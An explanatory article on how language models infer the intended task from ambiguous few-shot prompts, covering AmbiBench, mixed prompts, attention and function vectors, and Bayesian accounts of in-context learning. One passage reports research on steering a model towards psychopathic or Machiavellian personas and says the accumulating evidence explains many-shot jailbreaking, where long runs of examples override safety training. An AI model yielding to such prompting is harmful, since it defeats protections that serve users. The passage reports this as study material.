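# How language models infer the task from ambiguous few-shot examples

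## What makes a few-shot prompt ambiguous

In-context learning is a language model's ability to carry out a task shown by examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a model might be given the prompt "let: let; put: put; make: made; swim:" and have to supply the next word. If the task is to give the past tense, the answer is "swam". But the first two pairs also fit the task of copying the word, since "let" and "put" do not change in the past tense. Only "make: made" rules out copying, so without that pair "swim" would be as good an answer as "swam".

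Each input-output pair is an example, or shot, so this is a 3-shot prompt. The last word, "swim", is the test input, which the model must answer. Counting shots comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3. In that paper, "few-shot" meant as many examples as the prompt had room for, typically 10 to 100, whereas work on ambiguous prompts often uses 3, 5 or 10. The term doesn't specify whether a model learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The GPT-3 paper states this explicitly, and *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, quotes the statement.

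The task can be unfamiliar to the model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a prompt of a dozen lines such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". Given a new complaint, the model answers "bar", although nothing in its training linked that label to a bad meal. Those two lines alone would also fit a different rule, such as "bar" for sentences about restaurants and "foo" for sentences about friends, so the other lines have to rule it out.

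A reading is a task that fits at least one example in the prompt. If the task is written as a function g from inputs to outputs, it fits an example (x, y) when g(x) = y. Given two readings, g₁ and g₂, an example is ambiguous if both map x to y, and identifying if only one does. For instance, if the two readings are past tense and copying, "let: let" is ambiguous and "make: made" is identifying. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) uses the same two adjectives for its pools of examples; some other papers write "unambiguous" for "identifying".

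Both labels depend on which readings the experimenter considers. "Made" is the past participle of "make" as well as its past tense, so every example in the opening prompt also fits a third task, "give the past participle", for which the answer is "swum". Including the pair "swim: swam" among the examples would have ruled out both the participle and copying. Few people would think of the participle first, and an experimenter who had not thought of it would call "make: made" identifying.

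### Ambiguous tasks and ambiguous inputs

Prompts of this sort are common because a handful of examples will usually fit more than one rule. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, the paper behind the AmbiBench benchmark, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) use the term "task ambiguity" for cases where more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples provided. They distinguish this from an ambiguous input to a clear task, such as being asked to say whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clear, but the sentence does not contain enough information to do it, and more examples of resolved pronouns would not reveal whose phone it was. In the verb prompt, the input "swim" is clear but it is uncertain what to do with it, so one more well-chosen example can remove the ambiguity.

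A prompt with no examples can also leave the task unclear. In *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026) discuss the prompt "Albert Einstein was", which could continue in many ways depending on what the writer intends. They treat few-shot examples as a way to reduce this kind of ambiguity.

Several examples together can identify the task even when no single example does. In one of the tasks that Tamkin and colleagues built, the label X might depend on whether a sentence has a human subject or on whether it describes an indoor place. The solver isn't told which value of the feature gets the X, so there are four possible rules: "human", "not human", "indoor" and "outdoor". If "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X, the rule could be "human" or "indoor". If "The bear is in the museum" is also labeled X, that example alone fits "not human" or "indoor",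 so only "indoor" fits both. As Tamkin and colleagues note, extra examples narrow the choice in this way only when the features vary independently enough of one another.

### Underspecified and mixed prompts

When the features never vary separately, the prompt is underspecified because every example fits the same readings. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts deliberately built this way. In one, every text labeled 1 is a positive film review and every text labeled 0 is a negative restaurant review, so the label could track sentiment or topic. The prompts contain 16 examples, eight per label, but adding more of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity.

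Si and colleagues tested which reading a model had adopted by giving it inputs on which the two readings disagree, such as a positive restaurant review, and counting how often its answer matched each reading. With two possible labels, the two shares add up to one, and a share of one half means that the model has no strong preference. The result measures a preference because both answers are consistent with the prompt.

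A mixed prompt contains both ambiguous and identifying examples, so a solver can work out the task. The opening prompt is mixed with respect to copying and the past tense, so "swam" is right, "swim" is wrong, and the experimenter can report plain accuracy. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) made harder mixed prompts using verbs such as "put" and "spread", with as many as seven ambiguous examples out of ten. The model's wrong answers were mostly copies of the test input, as one would expect if the ambiguous examples had made it favour copying.

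Mixed prompts also arise by accident. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, a 2026 paper on why models respond so differently to different wordings of a task, gives the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name the maker of a product. Only the second example also fits "name the country", because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. The model answered "America", but the correct answer in the dataset was "Dodge". The researchers noticed the pattern while looking through errors.

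Percentages from underspecified and mixed prompts are not interchangeable. Suppose a model gives the past tense 80% of the time. After an underspecified prompt, that figure measures how strongly the model leans towards the past tense. After a mixed prompt, it is a success rate, but the same leaning may have raised it, because a model that favoured the past tense from the start would score well even if it ignored "make: made". Running both kinds of prompt on the same pair of readings helps to separate the leaning from the effect of examples like "make: made". Si and colleagues did this by comparing underspecified prompts with versions in which some examples fit only one of the readings.

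*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* has features of both designs. For each task, it uses one pool of ten ambiguous pairs and another of ten identifying pairs, and draws the 2, 4 or 8 examples in each prompt from a single pool. Prompts from the ambiguous pool contain no identifying example, but the paper still scores the answers against one intended rule. Accuracy on those prompts therefore depends partly on whether the model's default reading matches the intended one. It may also depend on what the examples establish together, since pairs that each fit more than one rule may not all fit the same rules.

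### Five tasks with a rival reading

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the most systematic set of mixed prompts. It uses five ambiguous tasks, each with a known source of confusion. The alternative interpretation is copying in four of the tasks and translation into another language in the Japanese task.

| Intended task | Ambiguous example | Identifying example | Rival reading | Rival's answer to the identifying input |
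|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | let: let | make: made | Copy the word | make |
| Simplified to Traditional Chinese | 堂: 堂 | 卫: 衛 | Copy the character | 卫 |
| English to Japanese | university: 大学 | onion: 玉ねぎ | Translate into Chinese | 洋葱 |
| English to French | menu: menu | soldier: soldat | Copy the word | soldier |
| Capitalise the word | Jupiter: Jupiter | indigo: Indigo | Copy the word | indigo |

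In the past-tense task, the ambiguous examples are irregular verbs with the same form in both tenses. The Chinese task converts between the Simplified characters of mainland China and the older Traditional ones. Many characters are identical in both scripts, so converting them gives the same result as copying them. Some words, such as "menu", are spelled the same in French and English. In the capitalisation task, proper nouns such as "Jupiter" are already capitalised, so applying the rule doesn't change them.

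In the Japanese translation task, the ambiguous examples are English words whose Japanese translation is also correct Chinese. For example, 大学 means "university" in both languages. A model that sees only such pairs can infer that it should translate, and roughly which script to use, but not whether to answer in Japanese or Chinese. An example with "onion" resolves the ambiguity because the Japanese word ends in characters from a syllabary that Chinese does not use.

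This difference affects how a model can tell ambiguous examples from identifying ones. In the four copying tasks, the output is identical to the input in every ambiguous example and different in every identifying one, so a model can sort them by comparing the two strings, even if it has no idea what the task is. In the Japanese task, the input and output never match, so this comparison doesn't help. The written form still offers some clues, such as the syllabary in the word for onion, but in general the model has to know something about both languages. A result that holds in all five tasks is therefore harder to attribute to string comparison than one that holds only in the four copying tasks.

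Wang and colleagues aimed for two ambiguous examples to every identifying one. They wanted enough ambiguous examples to create a real conflict, and enough identifying ones to keep performance away from zero and the maximum, where differences are hard to see. A 3-shot prompt, like the one at the head of this section, fits the ratio exactly, while 5-shot and 10-shot prompts can only approximate it. In one arrangement, the identifying examples are second and fourth in the 5-shot prompts, and third, sixth and ninth in the 10-shot prompts. The team also ran a second arrangement with the examples in different positions, so that they would not mistake an effect of position for an effect of content.

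Five ordinary tasks without planted ambiguity, including country to capital and person to sport, serve as a comparison. Two of them, present to past tense and English to French, also appear among the ambiguous tasks, so for these two the intended task stays the same and only the choice of examples changes between the two sets.

### Attention and the function vector

A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model used in much of this research, has 26 layers and uses a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token.

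Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Because all layers read from this sum and write to it, a layer can use information added by a much earlier one.

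Most of a layer's components work on one position at a time. Attention heads are the exception, and they are the reason that "make: made" can influence what the model writes after "swim". A head moves information from one position to another. It computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query at the receiving position and the key at a sending position determine how much the first takes from the second, and the value is the content that moves. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer design, give the rule for all positions at once:

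Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of components in a key. For a single receiving position i, the head multiplies its query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each available position j, component by component, and adds up the products. This gives a score that is high when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more components. The softmax then turns the scores into weights:

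weight of j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

The sum in the denominator runs over all available positions m. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a head can attend more to one example only by attending less to something else. Suppose, for illustration, that a head could attend to only three positions, one for each example in the opening prompt, and that the scaled scores were 0 for "let: let", 0 for "put: put" and 2 for "make: made". The weights would be about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the head's output would consist mostly of the third example's value vector. Wang and colleagues find that attention in real models also favours examples that identify the task.

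Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, separately from the values, which determine what information is passed on. An example in the prompt could thus gain influence either by drawing more attention or by supplying better information for the same attention, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The third example in a prompt can therefore use information from the first, but not the other way around, and the last position can use information from all the examples. In the prompts of Bakalova and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues, the last position is the separator after the test input, which corresponds to the final colon in "swim:", and the model produces its answer there.

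*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) both found a compact representation of the task at this last position. Todd and colleagues add up the average outputs of a small set of attention heads to get a function vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the task. Hendel and colleagues take their vector directly from the residual stream. Inserting either vector while the model processes a prompt with no examples can make it perform the task. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

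## Task inference as weighing evidence between readings

Someone reading the verb prompt can draw on two things: a sense of which tasks are likely in general, and how well each task fits the examples. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, combines them. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a language model acts as if it held a probability for every task before reading the prompt (its prior) and updated that probability with each example:

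P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(example 1 | task) × ... × P(example n | task)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a task given the examples. Each factor P(example | task) is a likelihood, the probability of that example if this were the task. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be divided by their total to add up to one.

The model doesn't have to commit to a single task. Its prediction is an average over all tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

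P(answer | test input, examples) = Σ P(answer | test input, task) × P(task | examples)

If the only two readings are copying the word and giving its past tense, the probability of answering "swam" to "swim" is the posterior probability of the past-tense reading.

A language model learns to make the averaged prediction directly, without anyone writing down a prior as an analyst would in ordinary statistics. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that training therefore sets the balance between prior and evidence, and that a user cannot directly adjust it.

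### The verb prompt in numbers

With two readings, odds are easier to handle than probabilities. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of copying rather than forming the past tense (the numbers here are invented for illustration). Each ambiguous example, such as "let: let", doubles the odds for copying. Each identifying example, such as "make: made", multiplies them by 0.05. That factor is not zero because "made" could be a slip in a list of copied words.

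After two ambiguous examples and one identifying example, the odds for copying are 3 × 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, so the probability of the past tense is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 62%. The last column of the table shows the results if ambiguous examples have a factor of 1 and so don't change the odds.

| Prompt | Ambiguous examples | Identifying examples | Past tense, factor of 2 | Past tense, factor of 1 |
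|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-shot | 2 | 1 | about 62% | about 87% |
| 5-shot | 3 | 2 | about 94% | about 99% |
| 10-shot | 7 | 3 | about 95% | over 99.9% |

If each ambiguous example doubles the odds for copying, going from 5 to 10 shots barely helps, because the four extra ambiguous examples multiply those odds by 16 while the extra identifying example divides them by 20. The mix of examples matters more than the total. A 10-shot prompt with eight ambiguous examples and two identifying ones would leave the past tense at about 34%, well below the 3-shot prompt.

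### When an ambiguous example counts as evidence

It may seem odd that "let: let" could favour copying, since both tasks turn "let" into "let". Whether it does depends on how the solver assumes the inputs were chosen. The likelihood of an example has two parts:

P(example | task) = P(input | task) × P(output | input, task)

Both readings give an ambiguous example's output the same probability, so the example can favor one reading only if its input is more likely under that reading. If the person who wrote the prompt chose the inputs without regard to the task, the input is equally likely under both readings, and the example favors neither. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) make this assumption in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, where inputs come from one fixed distribution regardless of the task.

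*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes instead that the task generates the whole example, including the input, so the choice of input is evidence about the task. Most English verbs change in the past tense, so a list of past-tense examples would seldom contain several that don't. If unchanging verbs made up 5% of the inputs in past-tense lists and 10% of those in copying lists, each one would double the odds for copying. But a copying list could contain any word, so a list made up entirely of verbs is some evidence for the past tense.

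This matters for the mixed prompts of Wang and colleagues, which contain about two ambiguous examples for every identifying one. In a random sample of English verbs, a far smaller share would keep the same form in the past tense. A solver that treats the choice of inputs as evidence would count the surplus against the past-tense reading, even though the experimenters added those verbs only to make the task harder.

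Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, connects the value of examples to the ambiguity of language in general. Jiang calls a language unambiguous if every message reveals its writer's intention with certainty, as a computer program does, and ε-ambiguous if the true intention has a probability of at least 1 − ε given the message. Jiang treats natural languages as ε-ambiguous. Jiang proves that in an unambiguous language, an ideally trained model that has read an instruction and some examples already predicts as well as if it knew the intention, so further examples help only where the language leaves some doubt.

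In Jiang's theory of ambiguous language, the ambiguities of independent messages multiply, so two messages with ambiguities of 0.2 and 0.3 would together have an ambiguity of 0.06. Jiao and colleagues object that this theory implies examples always reduce ambiguity, when in practice they sometimes don't. They attribute the problem to Jiang ignoring unequal priors over tasks.

The invented numbers for the verb prompt show how the multiplication can fail. After one ambiguous example, the odds for copying over the past tense are 6 to 1, so the ambiguity about the past tense is 6/7, or 0.86. Multiplying two such values gives 0.73, which suggests that a second ambiguous example reduces the ambiguity. But by Bayes' rule the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the ambiguity to 0.92, so the second example makes the past-tense reading less likely.

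### What Xie and colleagues proved

Xie and colleagues offered an explanation of why learning to predict the next word might lead a language model to apply Bayes' rule, even though ordinary models are not explicitly trained to do so. Documents follow patterns. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what sort of document it is reading. It uses the same ability on a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German; Mahatma Gandhi was Indian; Marie Curie was".

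In their theory, each training document has a hidden concept drawn from a prior over concepts. The concept sets the behaviour of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token from each. A prompt joins independent examples that share one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. This makes prompts look unlike the training documents; biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Because of this mismatch, the standard theorems on how posteriors converge don't apply, and most of the proof deals with that problem.

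The proof compares each wrong concept θ with the right one, θ*. After n examples, the likelihood of the prompt under θ, relative to its likelihood under θ*, is

exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) = (1/n) log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

If rₙ settles at a negative value, this ratio shrinks exponentially and the wrong concept drops out of the average. Xie and colleagues show that this happens when each example carries enough information to tell the two concepts apart:

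Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > error from the start of each example + error from the delimiters

KLⱼ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the j-th token of an example, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Longer examples help because the sum covers the input tokens as well as the output. If the inequality holds for every wrong concept, the model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. If some wrong concepts are too similar to the correct one to rule out, the excess error still falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

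The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The model must match its training distribution exactly, the right concept must be among those in the training data, and the delimiter must not strongly favour a wrong concept. The examples must also be sampled from the right concept, and a prompt deliberately packed with unchanging verbs violates this assumption. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many examples, so it doesn't predict accuracy for 3, 5 or 10.

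Wakayama and Suzuki's theory covers finite prompts. They split a model's average error into the gap between the trained model and an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that even the ideal predictor would have. In their setting, uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Their proof applies to a simplified transformer with uniform attention, which gives every example the same weight.

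Xie and colleagues also trained small models on synthetic documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, up to 64 examples of ten tokens each. When the training data contained only one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. The models also failed on prompts from concepts absent from their training, as a Bayesian learner would, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

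### Belief as the number of examples grows

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) turns the Bayesian account into a formula that can be fitted to real models. The formula uses the logarithm of the odds, so the evidence from each example is added rather than multiplied. In the invented example, the log odds for the past tense start at −1.1, fall by 0.7 with each ambiguous example and rise by 3.0 with each identifying one.

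Bigelow and colleagues consider two alternatives, a target concept and everything else. After N examples of the target concept, the model's log odds for it are

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

and its belief in the concept is 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)). The term b is the log of the prior odds, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α were zero, each example would add the same amount, as in the verb calculation. A positive α makes each further example count for less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues included this discount because earlier studies had found that models learn from long prompts in this way. The remaining term, a·m, covers activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector of strength m to the model's activations to push it towards a concept. In the formula, steering works like a change to the prior.

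Their main tests asked the model whether it would say a given statement, after example answers that matched a particular persona. Three of the five personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic. The fourth believed that nothing is morally right, and the fifth that life has no meaning. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has training that discourages such answers, so its prior for each persona was low. The prompts contained up to 128 examples, and the team measured the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". They also tested two other models of similar size and a sentiment task with swapped labels.

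The formula fitted well. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Setting the log odds to zero also gives the number of examples at which belief should pass one half:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

These predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones.

The formula implies that behaviour can change quite suddenly even though evidence builds up smoothly. With made-up values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, belief in the target concept is about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds would move the 50% point from 36 examples to 16. Near that point, a small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore switch the model from one behaviour to the other. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that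 this explains many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long run of examples overcomes a model's safety training.

The fit is good evidence that a running total of log odds describes these models, but every example in the prompts favoured the target concept, so the experiment could not show whether an ambiguous example like "let: let" is neutral. The formula also handles only two alternatives at a time, and it has four adjustable parameters. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to average behaviour, which it matches better than individual responses.

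### Order effects and the martingale objection

If the examples are independent samples of one task, a Bayesian solver's answer should not depend on their order, because the likelihoods in Bayes' rule give the same product in any order. But Xie and colleagues found that order affected accuracy in their own small models. When they tried all 24 orders of each set of four examples, accuracy differed by 10 to 40% between orders of the same set. They noted that GPT-3 behaves similarly.

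Statisticians call data exchangeable when reordering them doesn't change their probability. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses that this is an assumption about how the data arise, not about the network that processes them. A shuffled list of verb pairs is exchangeable even if a model treats its order as meaningful. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, the model's own predictions are exchangeable exactly when some combination of prior and likelihood could have produced them.

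Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this connection to test the account. They focused on the martingale property, which any exchangeable predictor must have:

P(item n+1 = z | first n items) = P(item n+k = z | first n items), for every k

The probability on the right averages over everything the model might generate in between. Suppose a model has been given two verb pairs and assigns a 60% probability to the task being past tense. If it then generates a third pair itself, that probability may rise or fall depending on the pair, but the average over all the pairs it might generate must remain 60%. Otherwise the model would be learning from data it invented.

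Falck and colleagues gave models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families a list of data and had them continue it many times. Given 50 outcomes of a biased coin, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor for the next 25, but GPT-4 often did not. The models left that range more often when they generated 100 outcomes. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

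Their tests were deliberately small and synthetic, and long continuations are a harsh standard for few-shot prompting, which requires only one answer. As the team acknowledged, a model with a slight chance of error at each step will probably make a mistake somewhere in 100 steps. Sensitivity to order is harder to dismiss because it can change even a single answer.

### Replies to the objection

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure in bits how much worse a model's predictions are than a Bayesian's. One extra bit means the model gave the actual outcome half the probability that the Bayesian did.

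After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones, and the 14B model's were 0.011 bits worse. These figures include a 1% mix of uniform guessing, which keeps every probability above zero. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, most clearly in short sequences, where a frequency count assigns zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

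The model's predictions match Bayesian ones less closely when there is little data and the task is harder. When Qwen2.5-7B continued a list of number pairs related by a noisy straight line, its predictions were 0.77 bits from the Bayesian ones after 4 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100. Few-shot prompts have closer to 4 examples than 100.

Chlon and colleagues traced order sensitivity to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it made the same predictions regardless of order, apart from rounding error. In a separate test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, reordering eight examples typically changed the probability of the right answer by less than two percentage points. But the task in MMLU is obvious from the questions, and order may well matter more when the model has to infer the task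 from the examples.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the martingale test in a more ordinary setting. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the list with five answers that the model had given independently, and also when they fine-tuned the model for consistency.

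Kim and colleagues see the violation as largely temporary. They also note that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't guarantee it. Stable beliefs can be inaccurate. On a set of commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when its answer came from the unaided sequence.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats current models as approximately Bayesian. It tries to bring them closer to Bayesian behaviour by making their predictions less dependent on the order of the examples and by filtering out generated data that break the Bayesian assumption.

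### Priors stated in the prompt

All these tests have to guess at the model's prior. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, got around this by stating a prior in the prompt. Each prompt listed noisy measurements of a hidden number and asked for the next one. An added sentence gave a likely value for the hidden number, m, and how far off it might be. The Bayesian prediction is then a weighted average,

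(c·m + n·ȳ) / (c + n)

where ȳ is the average of the n measurements and c is the number of measurements that the sentence is worth. With c = 36 and four measurements, the sentence should get 90% of the weight.

When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they all gave too little weight to such precise statements. For each model, a statement was worth less than a third as many examples as it would be to a Bayesian. With reasoning, four of the six models came close to the Bayesian predictions: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B.

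Another version of the experiment resembles a choice between two readings. The prompt warned that the added sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, so the model had to judge from the measurements whether to believe it. The sentence was now worth 5.0 examples to a Bayesian predictor, but only 0.3 to one that never revised its initial 90% trust. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 matched the Bayesian figure when they used reasoning, but got only about 1 example's worth from the sentence when they didn't.

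Reasoning lets a model work through the calculation before it answers, so these successes don't show that a model weighs evidence this way when it answers immediately. Most experiments on ambiguous few-shot prompts, including those on attention and function vectors, study immediate answers, so the results without reasoning are more relevant to them. Those results suggest that models respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

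Nguyen and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on a related task. When one in ten training descriptions was for the wrong task, the networks still discounted descriptions slightly in a test where every description was correct. Without examples, they had no evidence that the descriptions had become more reliable, so they used the weighting learned in training.

### What "as if Bayesian" claims about the machinery

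The Bayesian account describes how a model's answers depend on its prompt. A model could fit that description without storing a list of tasks, keeping a probability for each one or multiplying probabilities. Wakayama and Suzuki's simplified transformer turns each example into a vector, averages the vectors and combines the result with the test input. It can approximate Bayesian prediction without explicitly representing a posterior. Because its attention is uniform, an example that identifies the task can have more influence than the others only through the content of its vector. Real models can also give such an example more attention, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which of these mechanisms they use.

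A single prompt can't test the account, because almost any split between "swim" and "swam" is Bayesian for some choice of prior and likelihoods. Testing it requires applying the same numbers to other prompts. If "make: made" divides the odds for copying by 20 in one mixture, it should do so in other mixtures and at any position in the prompt. The account partly passes this test in the crossover predictions of Bigelow and colleagues, but fails it on order effects.

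Chlon and colleagues could read a running count of zeros and ones almost perfectly from a model's activations. They then copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts. This moved the prediction 88% of the way towards the first prompt's, whereas copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model was therefore using a summary of the evidence that a Bayesian would also need, although Chlon and colleagues don't claim that it contains a literal posterior. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, which suggests that something like a belief is concentrated there. Neither experiment shows how a model represents two rival readings of the same examples. It may do so through attention heads that promote the vocabulary of particular tasks.

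## How accuracy changes as examples are added

On the Bayesian account, an extra example helps a model identify the task only if it distinguishes between interpretations that are still possible. In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues built AmbiBench to measure how well language models and people identify the task as examples are added. The models they tested have long been superseded, but the design can still be used to calculate how much each additional example helps.

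AmbiBench has six tasks. In each one, the solver has to detect one feature of a sentence and answer X or Y. The features come in three pairs:

- human or animal subject, and indoor or outdoor location
- religious or secular leader, and "he" or "she"
- proper or common noun, and negation or affirmation

A program generates the sentences from templates. Each sentence has a value for both features in its pair, and the program picks each value with probability one half, independently of the other.

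In the main test, each prompt began with an instruction that did not name the category, followed by 20 sentences. The model or person labelled each sentence and then saw the correct label, so a single prompt measures accuracy as examples are added. Each model received 720 of these prompts. The 96 human participants, recruited online, each worked through only one sequence, because people who did several might carry over what they learned, which a model with fixed weights cannot do.

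### The best possible curve

Before the first example, any answer is a guess. The first example leaves two of the four possible rules, such as "human" and "indoor" when "The researcher is in the museum" is labelled X. The next sentence is equally likely to be any of four kinds:

| Next sentence | Label if the subject decides | Label if the location decides | Does the label settle the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
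| Human, indoor | X | X | No |
| Animal, outdoor | Y | Y | No |
| Human, outdoor | X | Y | Yes |
| Animal, indoor | Y | X | Yes |

Each example after the first therefore settles the task with a probability of one half, and the task is still open after n examples with a probability of (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. Tamkin and colleagues compared their solvers with a "Bayesian oracle", which is always right once the examples settle the task and at chance before that. Its expected accuracy after n examples is

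1 − 1/2 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

An ideal learner could do slightly better than the oracle. While the examples fit both remaining rules, those rules agree on half of all sentences, so a learner that uses this agreement is right 75% of the time rather than 50%. Its overall accuracy with n examples is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, which the oracle reaches with n + 1 examples.

| Examples | Chance that the task is still open | Oracle's accuracy | Ideal learner's accuracy |
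|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Both curves are nearly flat after five examples, so a solver that still improves between 5 and 10 is mostly making better use of information it already had at 5. This calculation doesn't apply to the mixed prompts in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, which contain an example that distinguishes the two readings at every length. An oracle that knew both readings would score 100% on those prompts at 3, 5 and 10 shots.

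### People and models on AmbiBench

All the models were much less accurate than the oracle, and their accuracy rose more gradually as examples were added. The best were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human feedback. Both did better than the human participants, who did about as well as two models without this training, AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo (178 billion parameters) and OpenAI's curie (6.7 billion).

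Neither size nor human feedback reliably improved accuracy on its own. Without human feedback, curie was consistently more accurate than the larger davinci, which had 175 billion parameters. Human feedback greatly improved the davinci-sized model but made the curie-sized one worse. By the end of the sequence, even the smallest models always answered X or Y, so their errors came from failing to identify the relevant feature rather than from getting the format wrong.

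Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling the best models superhuman, because the human participants may have got tired or distracted over 20 sentences. However, most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task and did not seem to be guessing at random.

The models could also do a task without being able to name it. When asked to name the withheld category after the 20 examples, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 sometimes answered correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four categories.

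### Two examples that leave the task open

A separate test used prompts that left the task ambiguous. Each contained two examples in which the features changed together, such as a human indoors for one label and an animal outdoors for the other. The test input then combined the features differently, such as a human outdoors. When the instruction did not name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected.

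Negation was the exception, because every participant answered correctly when it was the intended feature, even though nothing in the prompt pointed to it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people, unlike the models, find negation especially noticeable. But someone who always went by negation would get every answer wrong when the proper noun decided the label. Also, only eight or nine people saw the negation task, since the condition's 51 participants were split across six tasks.

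When the instruction named the category, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci.

Tamkin and colleagues also tested a more practical case, asking text-davinci-002 to write commands that create storage folders on Amazon's cloud service. Both examples in the prompt created a folder for someone with a Japanese name in Amazon's Japanese region, so the rule could be "always use this region" or "choose a region to suit the name". Given a new name, the model sometimes followed one rule and sometimes the other. It switched regions far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the team added one example that paired a non-Japanese name with the Japanese region, the model handled other names of the same origin almost perfectly.

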